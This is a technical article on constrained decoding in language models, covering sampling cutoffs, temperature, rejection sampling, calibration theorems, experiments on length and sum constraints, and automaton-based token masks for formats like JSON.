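# Constraint satisfaction in autoregressive decoding: token masks and guarantees about whole outputs

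## Next-token sampling and constraints on whole outputs

Constrained decoding makes a language model produce text that meets a fixed requirement, such as a data format that another program has to read, the grammar of a query language, or a number of syllables. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, but the requirement applies to the whole text, so a choice that looks harmless at one step can make the finished text fail the requirement. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes a familiar example in which a user asks for a line of exactly twelve syllables and the model's line is one syllable off.

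### Writing one token at a time

Tokens are short strings of characters that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary often contains more than 100,000 tokens (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*). An autoregressive model gives a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. The tokens generated so far are called the prefix.

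*XGrammar-2* (2026) describes one decoding step. The model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, giving probabilities that sum to one. A sampler draws a token according to these probabilities, and the token is added to the prefix. The process repeats until the sampler draws a special end token.

The probability of a complete output y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

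P(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If an output consists of two words and an end token, chosen with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. These products add up to one over all complete outputs, provided that generation always stops. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can ensure that it stops by forcing the end token once the output reaches a maximum length. This maximum, counted in tokens, is the output's token budget.

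Tokens do not correspond one-to-one with characters. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening square brackets in a row, which can be generated as one, two or three tokens. A rule about characters therefore has to be translated into a rule about tokens.

Most systems adjust the probabilities before sampling from them. The most common adjustment is temperature. The system divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model completes a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the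 next token is "light" with probability 98.3% and "sunlight" with probability 1.3%. At temperature 3, these probabilities are 34.4% and 8.1%. The ratio between them falls from about 76 to its cube root, about 4, but "light" remains more likely. The rest of the probability at temperature 3 is spread over thousands of other tokens, many of them bad.

Cutoff rules limit that tail. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Each rule sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the sampler rescales the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to one. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, top-p still keeps "water", "sunshine" and "moisture" and leaves "light" at 38.2%, while min-p keeps only "light" (80.9%)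 and "sunlight" (19.1%).

A cutoff can also remove too much. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, found that when a document starts with "Donald", top-p allows only "Trump" as the next word. Samplers usually apply temperature before the cutoff, so temperature can also change which tokens remain. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) compares cutoffs on "The capital of France is" at temperatures 1 and 5. Its own rule picks "Paris" at both, while the others let in varying amounts of noise.

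All of these rules depend only on how probable a token is, not on whether it is compatible with a required format or sum. A token mask, the usual tool for enforcing a format, also sets some next-token probabilities to zero, but it does so for tokens that are incompatible with the requirement.

### The valid set and the constrained target

The valid set is the set of all complete outputs that satisfy the constraint. The sum of the model's probabilities over that set is the chance that an unconstrained output is valid. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity validity.

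A completable prefix is a partial output that at least one continuation turns into a valid output. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The output 5+7 is valid, but 2+2 and 1+1+1 are not. The prefix 1+2 is completable even though 2 is even, because the next token might be another digit, as in 1+221. The prefix 1+2+ is not completable, because the second plus sign ends the number 2. The same applies to program code. Adding the number 1 to a piece of text would probably count as a type error in a finished program, but an unfinished program can continue by taking the length of that text, which is a number.

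Whether a prefix can be completed can also depend on how many tokens are left. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish prefixes that can be completed with no length limit from those that can be completed within the token budget.

The constrained target is the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid set V and rescaled. If P(V) is the total probability of V, the target gives each valid output y the probability P(y) / P(V) and every other output zero. For example, if P(V) is 0.1, two valid outputs with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 under the target. The first is still twice as probable as the second, and preserving such ratios is the formal goal of *AdapTrack* (2025).

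Many papers measure how far a sampling method's distribution is from the target using total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outputs. The unconstrained model is at distance 1 − P(V) from the constrained target, because their probabilities differ most for the event that the output is valid, which has probability 1 under the target and P(V) under the model.

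### What a checker has to remember

Constraints differ in how much a program must remember about the prefix to judge the next token. The easiest case is an output that must begin with certain words, since the system can insert those words and let the model continue from there.

A finite automaton can check whether text follows a regular format. It has a fixed number of states, rules for moving between them as it reads each symbol, and some states marked as acceptable places to stop. Dang and colleagues draw one for records with a single integer field named x. However long the integer grows, the automaton only has to track that it is inside the integer and doesn't need to store the digits it has read.

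A finite automaton cannot check text with unlimited nesting because it has a fixed number of states. A context-free grammar allows such nesting because it is a set of rewriting rules that can refer to one another and to themselves, so a list can contain another list, to any depth. To check this text, a program needs a stack, in which the last item added is the first removed. Each opening bracket goes on the stack, and each closing bracket must match the one on top. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. Because the stack can grow without limit, the automaton has infinitely many possible configurations. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, give this as the reason why lookahead methods built for finite automata do not carry over directly. Context-free grammars already cover many tasks. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without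 Finetuning* contains grammars for 14 language-processing tasks, all of them context-free and most of them simple enough to be regular.

Constraints on sums and lengths require a running total. Pachet and Roy weight each token by its number of syllables and require the weights to add up to a fixed number. If every token has weight 1, this constrains length. A finite-state checker can still track the total. For a target of 20, it needs one state for each total from 0 to 20 and another for any total above 20. But the number of states grows with the target, and a total below the target does not guarantee that the remaining tokens can make up the difference.

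The hardest class of constraints concerns meaning. A compiler rejects a program that uses an undeclared variable or passes text to a function that expects a number, even when the syntax is correct. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that finite and pushdown automata are too weak to enforce such context-sensitive rules. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that most compilation failures come from type errors rather than parsing errors, so these rules matter in practice.

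Nagy and colleagues point out that, for constraints on meaning, whether a prefix has a valid completion is undecidable in general. No algorithm can answer the question for every prefix, even where checking a finished program is straightforward. Their checker for a typed programming language accepts every completable prefix, but it sometimes also accepts a dead end, which is a prefix that has passed every check so far but has no valid completion.

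Sampling outputs that meet a requirement with the right probabilities can be hard even if the requirement is trivial to check, because the model's next-token probabilities may depend on the entire prefix. Pachet and Roy stress that a small state tracking the constraint does not also capture everything the model's probabilities depend on.

### Two guarantees

A user of constrained generation may want every output to be valid, or may want valid outputs to appear with the probabilities they have under the constrained target. A sampler can achieve the first without the second. For example, if the target is uniform over 50 outputs and a program always prints the same one of them, the program never produces an invalid output, but its total variation distance from the target is 0.98.

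For a single function call that has to run, validity may be all that anyone needs. The probabilities start to matter when someone draws many outputs from the same prompt. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of fuzzing, in which engineers look for bugs by feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. The inputs must be valid, or the program rejects them, and they must vary, or they keep exercising the same few parts of the code. The paper therefore lists validity, convergence to the target and efficiency as separate requirements. Parys and colleagues also treat fidelity to the model's probabilities as a separate requirement.

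"Right" here means faithful to the model, which doesn't guarantee good output. If the model favours dull test files, the constrained target favours dull valid test files. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use a different standard. They assume that all valid answers are equally desirable, so they measure diversity against a uniform distribution over the valid set. A sampler could match the constrained target exactly and still do badly by that measure.

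### Generate, check, retry

Rejection sampling is simple and provides both guarantees. It samples a complete output from the model without constraining any tokens, returns the output if it is valid, and otherwise discards it and samples again.

The loop returns only outputs that pass the check, so they are all valid. Let v be the probability that a single attempt is valid. The loop returns a particular valid output y on attempt n if the first n − 1 attempts fail and the next one produces y, which has probability (1 − v)ⁿ⁻¹ × P(y). Summing over all n gives P(y) / v, which is the probability of y under the constrained target.

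The method also requires only a yes-or-no check on finished outputs. It never has to decide whether a prefix can be completed, so it works even for program properties where that question is undecidable. It is still limited by the sampler's settings. If top-k has removed a token, retrying will never produce the valid outputs that contain it.

However, this method takes 1/v attempts on average, and v can be tiny. Parys and colleagues put the acceptance rate below 1% in many structured domains. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, for test files for the database engine SQLite. Of 500 outputs, 2 satisfied the grammar. Two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they suggest that the model would write roughly 250 complete files for each one kept. A system that caps the number of attempts may return no output, although any output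 it does return still follows the target distribution.

### Three digits that sum to 20

A small example lets us calculate all these quantities exactly. A model writes three digits, one token each, and then stops. The digits must sum to 20. At every step the model gives each of the ten digits probability 0.1, whatever came before. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran real models on a similar task, digit sequences with a condition on their sum, because the whole valid set is known in advance. Real models give some digits higher probability than others. Since the model here does not, if a sampling method makes some valid outputs more likely than others, the difference comes from the method.

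Each of the 1,000 possible outputs has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Three nines make 27, so the digits sum to 20 when the amounts by which they fall short of 9 add up to 7. There are 36 ways to divide 7 among three ordered places, so the probability of validity is 0.036, and the constrained target gives each valid output a probability of 1/36, or about 2.8%.

Rejection sampling needs 1/0.036, or about 28, attempts on average. The chance that the first 28 attempts all fail is 36%, and it takes 82 attempts to bring the chance that every attempt fails below 5%.

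## How the ranking and spread of next-token probabilities affect validity

Unlike the uniform digit model in the last example, real models rank some tokens far above others. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied how this affects validity without token masks, when a developer can adjust only the temperature and the cutoff rule. They argue that it is hard to get output that is both valid and varied because models rank some invalid tokens above valid ones and concentrate probability on a few of the valid ones.

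### Order calibration and shape calibration

In their terms, a next token is valid if the prefix can still be completed into a valid output after the token is added. A model is order calibrated at a prefix if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It is shape calibrated if each next token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs it leads to. Shape calibration implies order calibration, because an invalid token leads to no valid outputs and so gets probability zero. Both terms are unrelated to the more common use of "calibration" for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

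If three digits must sum to 20 and the first is k, the other two must sum to 20 − k. Two digits cannot sum to more than 18, so k cannot be 0 or 1. Each k from 2 to 9 leaves k − 1 ways to finish. A 2 can be followed only by 9, 9, while a 9 has eight possible endings, from 2, 9 to 9, 2. Order calibration requires only that each first digit from 2 to 9 be at least as probable as 0 and 1. Shape calibration requires each k from 2 to 9 to have probability exactly (k − 1)/36, from 1/36 for a 2 to 8/36 for a 9.

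A model that is shape calibrated at every step produces all 36 valid outputs equally often and no invalid ones. The output 9, 9, 2 has probabilities of 8/36, 1/8 and 1 at its three steps, while 2, 9, 9 has 1/36, 1 and 1. Both products are 1/36 because each numerator cancels with the next denominator.

The uniform digit model is order calibrated on the first digit, since the definition allows ties. But a cutoff rule cannot separate the eight valid digits from the other two, because all ten have the same probability. The model is not shape calibrated, because it gives 2 and 9 the same probability even though 9 leads to eight times as many valid outputs as 2.

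Shape calibration is a demanding standard and an odd one for some tasks. It makes sense for random digits, where all valid answers are equally good. But a model also fails it if it prefers good story openings to merely acceptable ones, and few users would want to correct that preference.

### What a cutoff rule loses

Banayeeanzade and colleagues define a cutoff rule as any rule that sorts the tokens by probability and keeps some number of them from the top. The number can differ at every prefix and can be chosen by any criterion. This definition covers top-k, top-p and min-p, as well as newer adaptive rules such as *Min-k Sampling*, which cuts at a sharp drop in the sorted logits.

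Two quantities measure how well a cutoff does at a prefix. Precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of the prefix's valid outputs that the sampler can still reach. Suppose a model ranks the digits 5 to 9 on top at every step, and top-k with k = 5 keeps them. On the first digit, precision is 1 because all five are valid. Recall is 30/36 because the sampler can no longer reach the six valid outputs that start with 2, 3 or 4.

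Precision and recall can also be defined for the whole output. Whole-output precision is the probability that the output is valid when the sampler picks uniformly among the kept tokens. Whole-output recall is the share of all valid outputs that remain reachable. Each is a product with one factor per step.

An output is valid exactly when each of its tokens is valid given the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability, precision for whole outputs is therefore the product, over all steps, of the chance that the next token is valid given that the earlier ones were. Because the sampler picks uniformly among the kept tokens, each of these chances is the step's precision, averaged over the valid prefixes the sampler reaches. Recall for whole outputs is the chance that the cutoff keeps every token of an output drawn uniformly from the valid set. By the chain rule, this is also a product over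 all steps, and each factor is the step's recall, averaged over the valid outputs whose earlier tokens were all kept.

In the example, precision is 1 × 0.96 × 0.15 = 0.144. The second factor is 24/25 because, of the 25 pairs of kept digits, only 5, 5 leaves more than 9 for the last digit. The third is low because only one last digit completes the sum. That digit is among the five kept in 18 of the 24 remaining cases, and the sampler then picks it one time in five. Recall is 30/36 × 24/30 × 18/24 = 0.5. This cutoff raises the chance of a valid output from 3.6% to 14.4% but excludes half of the valid outputs.

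The theorem about cutoffs concerns steps where valid and invalid tokens are so mixed in the ranking that any cutoff with high precision must give up a fixed share of recall. Write α for a step's average precision and β for its average recall. A step is hard, for two positive thresholds η and ρ, if −log α ≤ η always implies −log β ≥ ρ. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the precision losses −log α add up to −log of the whole-output precision. If that precision must be at least 1 − δ, the losses cannot exceed −log(1 − δ) in total, and fewer than −log(1 − δ)/η of the hard steps can have a loss above η, apart from the borderline case. Each of the others costs at least ρ in recall. With m hard steps this gives

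recall ≤ exp(−ρ × [m + log(1 − δ)/η])

as long as the bracket is positive.

Suppose that keeping 99% precision at a hard step always loses at least 10% of recall, and that the user wants 95% validity. Five steps at 99% precision give 95.1% validity and six give 94.1%, so at most five hard steps can fall below 99%. If the output has 50 hard steps, at least 45 of them each lose at least a tenth of the outputs that were still reachable, so less than 0.9% of outputs remain reachable (0.9⁴⁵). With 100 hard steps, less than 0.005% remain.

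The exponential loss follows from the assumption that hard steps exist, but the proof does not establish how many a real task contains. The formal definition also requires a step to be hard for "every decoding rule", which has to mean every cutoff rule, because no step is hard for a token mask that keeps exactly the valid tokens and so has perfect precision and recall. The theorem also assumes that the sampler chooses uniformly among the kept tokens. Real samplers give the token at rank 500 far less probability than the one at rank 1, so a few improbable invalid tokens reduce validity less than the theorem predicts.

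### What temperature loses

Even with a perfect ranking, temperature can force a choice between validity and variety. To show this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure variety by the entropy of the valid outputs, −Σ p ln p, where p is an output's probability given that the result is valid. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of outputs, which is 36 for 36 equally likely outputs and approaches 1 as the probability of a single output approaches 1. Diversity is the effective number divided by the number of valid outputs, so it is 1 when all valid outputs are equally likely.

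In the theorem, probabilities shrink by a constant factor q from one rank to the next. This factor equals e^(−λ/T), where λ describes how sharp the distribution is and T is the temperature, so raising T brings q closer to 1. If the v valid tokens occupy the top v ranks, the sampler draws an invalid token with probability q^v. An output is valid only if every token is, so 99% validity for the whole output requires q^v ≤ 0.01 at every step.

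With two valid tokens at a step, q² ≤ 0.01, so q is at most 0.1 and the less likely valid token is at most a tenth as probable as the other. The most even possible split is therefore 10/11 to 1/11. Its entropy is about 0.305 nats, which corresponds to 1.36 effective tokens out of 2, or 68%. Entropies add across steps, so these percentages multiply. Ten such steps produce 1,024 valid outputs but cap diversity at 0.678¹⁰, or about 2%, which is equivalent to about 21 equally likely outputs.

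This cap is loose because it allows every step the full 1% error rate meant for the whole output. If ten equally sharp steps split that 1%, each can fail only about 0.1% of the time, so q must fall to about 0.03 and diversity drops to about 0.4%, or four effective outputs.

In general, if m steps have at least two valid tokens and validity must be at least 1 − ε, the theorem gives

diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

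where c(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. The cap therefore approaches 2⁻ᵐ as the user demands near-perfect validity. Lax demands cost much less. For 50% validity, the cap in the ten-step example is about 86%.

The theorem assumes that all valid outputs have the same length and that the number of valid next tokens depends only on the position. Freely chosen digits meet this condition because every step has ten valid tokens. If the digits must have a fixed sum, the number also depends on earlier digits. For example, a first digit of 2 leaves one valid second digit, while a first digit of 9 leaves eight.

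The most important assumption is that the probabilities decay at a constant rate. A model whose probabilities were level across the valid tokens and then dropped sharply would be both valid and diverse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fitted curves to the sorted logits of three open models on a range of tasks and found a roughly linear fall among the top tokens, which softmax turns into geometric decay. Further down, the logits fall only logarithmically, which leaves a long tail of improbable tokens. This tail makes high temperatures worse for validity than the theorem suggests. The researchers explain that invalid tokens vastly outnumber valid ones in the tail, so they receive most of the probability that a higher temperature moves away from the top tokens.

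### Testing the ranking on stories

Nobody can list all the valid stories, so measuring order calibration on open-ended writing requires an estimate of which tokens are valid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues fixed a prefix, forced the model to continue with a particular token, and let it finish by taking the most probable token at each step. A judge model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (an open model from Alibaba), then scored the text out of 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality. They set the threshold for a valid token at 9 on each score.

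In one test, the story began with "In". The top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a story about the last library and a score of 10. The token at rank 208 produced the non-word "Ineeded" and a score of 7, while "ebriated", at rank 507, turned the opening into "Inebriated" and scored 10. A cutoff low enough to admit "Inebriated" therefore also admits "Ineeded". The next-ranked token after "ebriated", a Chinese word, scored 5. "Darth", at rank 35,007, led to a story about Darth Vader's castle and a score of 10.

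To see how this develops over several steps, they built trees of continuations three tokens deep. At each step they tried every tenth token down to rank 1,000, giving 100 candidates per step and a million branches per tree. They repeated this ten times with random prompts and prefixes and computed the best trade-off between precision and recall that any cutoff could achieve. Even with the best cutoffs, raising precision lowered recall, and the trade-off got worse with each step.

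The judge's labels are noisy. On 100 texts, they matched human annotators' labels 80.9% of the time and those of another judge model, GPT-5.4, only 73.4% of the time. If about one label in five is wrong, even a perfectly ranked list would appear to mix valid and invalid tokens, so the experiment probably overstates the mixing somewhat. Sampling ten continuations per token instead of using the single most probable one barely changed the curves. This rules out one possible source of error, but not the judge's own errors.

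Across nine model sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the overall trade-off between precision and recall improved only slightly with size. At a fixed precision of 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. Each of these figures averages only three positions and prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

Another experiment measured how much the faulty ranking reduces variety in finished texts. For the first two steps, an "oracle" filter, which uses information that a real sampler lacks, allowed only tokens labeled valid. Generation then continued as usual. The comparison methods used whichever temperature and cutoff setting gave them the most diversity with at least 80% validity.

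| Method | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Embedding diversity measures how far apart the texts are in meaning, and Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences they share. The oracle leads on both, but its leads over top-k are small. The lead is 0.07 in embedding diversity, where the scores have a spread of about 0.15, and 0.02 on Self-BLEU. The oracle also drew uniformly from about 1,000 valid first tokens, so some of its advantage may come from a flatter distribution rather than the ranking.

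### Testing both faults on states and digits

No judge is needed when a task's full set of valid outputs is known. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked models to name a random US state or to generate short sequences of random digits. They then ran every valid sequence through each model to compute its exact probability at each temperature.

These tasks also allow a more revealing oracle, which receives the number of valid next tokens at each step, but not their identities, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. If the model is order calibrated, the kept tokens are exactly the valid ones, and a high temperature can then even out their probabilities without admitting invalid tokens. So if the oracle succeeds where ordinary cutoffs fail, the ranking was fine and the cutoffs kept the wrong number of tokens.

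For US states, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the oracle reached full validity and full diversity, but top-k, top-p and min-p did not. Each of these rules depends on an assumption about where the valid tokens end in the ranking. Top-k assumes that the number of valid tokens is roughly constant, top-p assumes that their combined probability is roughly constant, and min-p assumes that each has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

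With free digits, where every sequence is valid, the trade-off between validity and diversity steepened as sequences grew from two digits to four. A few sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. The oracle often came close to the ideal across four model families, although with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did not immediately reach high diversity.

When the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, the trade-off was even steeper, and the oracle fell clearly short because the ranking itself was wrong. If the sum must be exact, only one digit is valid at the last step, and the oracle keeps only the model's top choice. The output is valid only if that choice completes the sum, so order calibration there means getting the arithmetic right.

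However, it is unclear whether the models faced an exact sum. The main text says the digits had to sum to a specified target, but the prompt in the appendix says "at most" a given value, and the paper does not reconcile the two. Of the 1,000 sequences of three digits, 36 sum to exactly 20 and 916 sum to at most 20. In the looser version, 0 and 1 are valid first digits, and the last digit usually has several valid values. If the models received the "at most" prompt and the scoring required equality, the experiment penalised outputs that the instructions allowed. The finding that a sum constraint makes ranking harder is plausible in either case, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret without knowing which task the models received.

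The sequences were also short, because the number of cases grows exponentially with length. The theorems predict that the losses keep compounding over hundreds of tokens, but nobody has measured this directly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis and offer no new decoding method. They suggest that future methods use some signal of validity other than a token's rank.

### Other evidence on spread and cutoffs

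Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper, but several other groups have studied the same faults. The evidence is strongest on the shape of the distribution. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9 and read off the probabilities of the first output token. Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, an effective number of about 2.1 digits out of 10. Its base version, which has not had the training that turns it into an assistant, gave every digit between 5% and 14%, an effective number of about 9.6. Olmo-3 showed the same contrast, so the assistant training seems to cause much of the concentration.

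Changing the temperature, top-p or top-k did not fix this, and neither did letting the model reason first. At very high temperatures the samples came closer to uniform, but the models increasingly failed to put their answer in the required format. The temperature theorem describes this trade-off.

This bias can matter even when every answer is valid. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) points out that the correct answers in a multiple-choice test should be spread evenly over positions A to D, or students can exploit the pattern. Gu and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models strongly favour C. They also told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers at random with equal probability. If the choice were uniformly random, an attacker who picks the least-inspected server should succeed 75% of the time. The attacker's success rate was between 96.6% and 99.9% against three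 Gemini models.

Human writing provides evidence on ranking without the need for a judge model. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used five open models to check whether each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles would have survived a cutoff. Top-k with k = 10 excluded about 18% of the human tokens, while top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 each excluded about 8%. If exclusions were independent, an 8% rate would leave about 19% of 20-token passages reachable. But Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so the real share could be quite different.

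A rule that keeps every token above a fixed minimum probability excluded fewer human tokens than top-p with p = 0.95 (4.2% versus 4.7%), while keeping fewer than half as many tokens on average (91 versus 211). A better rule can therefore improve recall considerably at a given size, although none of the rules tested achieved full recall. These figures do not measure precision, because we cannot tell from human text which of the other kept tokens would have been mistakes.

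A problem similar to poor order calibration appears in word puzzles with spelling rules. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes some of the models' failures to over-reliance on plausibility, which makes them less likely to produce valid words with unusual spellings.

Cutoffs protect validity when the temperature is high enough to threaten it. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice test. They lost accuracy because they rambled until they hit the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Every cutoff rule helped these models at 1.3,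 and the best rule restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. On models less sensitive to temperature, no cutoff clearly improved accuracy at 0.7 or 1.0, the range where most systems operate. With only 50 questions per test, La Rosa could not rule out gains of up to nine points.

The case for min-p has weakened in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues proposed it to keep text coherent at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reports a new human evaluation in which min-p beat neither top-p nor plain sampling on quality, diversity or the balance between them. Its advantage appeared mainly at settings that lowered every method's scores.

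### Why models miss counts, lengths and sums

Requirements on totals make it unusually hard for a model to rank tokens correctly. If a text must have exactly 50 words, the end token is invalid until the 50th word is complete, and then it is the only valid token. The model must rank the end token first at that point and not before, even though the wording of the text may not indicate when that is.

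*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how much harder such requirements are by giving 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, writing tasks with 36 kinds of constraint and checking the results with a program. When given a single constraint, the models obeyed a ban on digits 99% of the time but made the integers in the text add up to a given sum only 49% of the time. The models ran at temperature 0, which always selects the top-ranked token, so random sampling cannot explain the failures. In each failed output, an invalid token must have ranked first at some step where a valid one was available, which is a failure of order calibration.

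Performance fell as constraints were added, and it fell fastest on those that require tracking throughout the text, such as word counts. Asking the models to plan before writing did not help. Self-correction and picking the best of five attempts let them handle only one or two more constraints at once.

Work on the internals of models suggests that they can keep count, so an inability to count may not be the explanation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that it adds up token lengths into a running character count, estimates the distance to the edge of the line, and uses that to determine when to break.

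A model can also represent the correct count internally and still give the wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, yet a linear readout could recover the correct count from nearly every layer, including the one where the wrong answer took over. Venkatesh traced the error to a single component late in the network, and switching it off changed the answer. The larger Qwen2.5 models in the study counted correctly. The models were counting words in the prompt, so the study is only indirect evidence of what happens when a model counts its own output.

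Models do better when they write the count down, as we would expect if the difficulty lies in using the count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tests a prompt that makes the model insert countdown markers as it writes. For a target length of 64, the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with exactly the right length rose from 2% to 68%. Across all models, 87% of the remaining failures with this prompt were off by one.

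Near misses are also common when the constraint is a sum. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) asked two models to divide a fixed power budget among many radio channels. When the models failed with fewer channels, they typically gave a list that resembled the optimal solution but went slightly over budget. With more channels, the main error was a list of the wrong length. OpenAI's o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time at 90 channels, and Gemini 3 Flash gave one more than half the time up to about 170 channels.

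*LIFEBench* (2025), a broad test of length instructions, found that long targets generally remain difficult, but the newest models can correct most of their errors on short texts when told about them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 19 models exactly how many words they were over or under and allowed up to eight revisions. Final success rates ranged from 1.5% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size alone did not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4% while Qwen3 32B, a model four times larger, reached only 30.0%. However, each revision produces a whole new draft, and the method needs a program to count the words and report the error.

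## How a format or grammar becomes a token mask

At every step, a token mask removes the next tokens that would break the format, which prevents violations that revision would correct only after the model had written them. The hard part is finding those tokens quickly, because formats are defined in terms of characters and grammar symbols, while the model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens.

### One masked decoding step

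A checker follows the output as it grows and keeps a state, such as the number of brackets still open. At each step, the checker uses its state to determine which tokens to permit, and the system sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity. Softmax gives those tokens zero probability and rescales the rest to sum to one. The sampler then draws a token, and the checker updates its state from the token's text.

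Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, define the permitted set as every token that leaves the prefix completable, plus the end token if the text so far is already valid. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and A is the permitted set, masked sampling draws each v in A with probability

q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over all w in A)

Any output that finishes with the end token is valid, because the sampler could draw that token only once the text was valid. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that generation will finish or that the content will make sense. A model can keep adding digits to an integer until it reaches its token budget.

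### An automaton for an object with one integer

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. Suppose the output must be a JSON object with a single integer field named x, like `{"x":42}`, with no spaces, minus signs or leading zeros. A regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, can describe this format, and standard software can turn the expression into a finite automaton. Suppose also that the model has only 13 tokens: `{`, `{"`, `"`, `x`, `":`, `:`, `0`, `7`, `42`, `}`, `}}`, `Sure` and the end token.

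| State | Text so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | `{`, `{"` |
| 1 | `{` | `"` |
| 2 | `{"` | `x` |
| 3 | `{"x` | `"`, `":` |
| 4 | `{"x"` | `:` |
| 5 | `{"x":` | `0`, `7`, `42` |
| 6 | `{"x":0` | `}` |
| 7 | `{"x":` and an integer that starts with 1 to 9 | `0`, `7`, `42`, `}` |
| 8 | a finished object | end token |

Say the model has written `{"x":` and gives probability 0.3 to `7`, 0.2 to `42`, 0.1 to `0`, 0.3 to a quotation mark (the start of a text value) and 0.1 to everything else. The mask keeps the three numbers, whose probabilities add up to 0.6. After rescaling, `7` has probability 1/2, `42` has 1/3 and `0` has 1/6. If the sampler draws `42`, the automaton moves to state 7, where the model can add digits or close the object.

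The table is an index that maps each state to its permitted tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) introduced this idea along with Outlines, a software library that implements it. Other tools at the time tested the whole vocabulary at every step, while Willard and Louf's algorithm does the work once, before generation. For each token, it starts from every state that can read the token's first character and follows the remaining characters. If the automaton can read them all, the algorithm adds the token to the starting state's list. During generation, finding the permitted tokens takes a single lookup, regardless of vocabulary size.

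Some automata also have dead states, which have no path to an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) therefore permits only tokens that lead to a live state.

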